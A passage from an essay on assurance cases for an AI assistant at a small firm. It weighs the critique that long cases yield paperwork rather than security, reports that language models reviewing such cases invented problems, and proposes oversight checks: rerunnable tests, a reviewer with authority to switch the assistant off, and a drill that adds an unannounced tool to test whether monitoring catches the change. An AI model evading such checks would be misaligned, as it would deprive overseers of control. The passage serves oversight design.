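Critics can object that assurance cases produce documents instead of security. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of very long cases may check the presentation and overlook the argument. They also tend to know less about the system than the people who wrote the case, who have a reason to want it approved.

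The problem may be worse in a small firm, where one person might build the assistant, write the case and approve it. In regulated industries, an outside authority normally decides whether to accept a case. Nobody at the tender firm has that role unless its directors assign it.

Handing the review to a language model would not solve this. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases and concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The models found some real faults, but they also invented problems and gave comments too general to be useful.

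Dykstra offers a better answer, a list of conditions for being accountable for a system that nobody fully understands. They include stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person and a visible record of what remains unknown. The tender firm's case could meet them in a few pages. Each supporting claim would need a link to a test that a reviewer can rerun, such as the prompt comparison, along with the date of the last result, the name of the claim's owner and what would disprove the claim.

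The reviewer also needs the authority to switch the assistant off, because the objection is right if the only response to a failed test is to add a paragraph to the document.

Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the delay between a change that undermines the evidence and the moment the organisation stops relying on that evidence. The tender firm could test this by having an administrator add a harmless new tool to a copy of the assistant without telling the person who maintains the case. If the start-up check stops the copy at once, the case is working as intended. If the tool is still there a month later and the document still lists the old ones, the firm is relying on outdated evidence.
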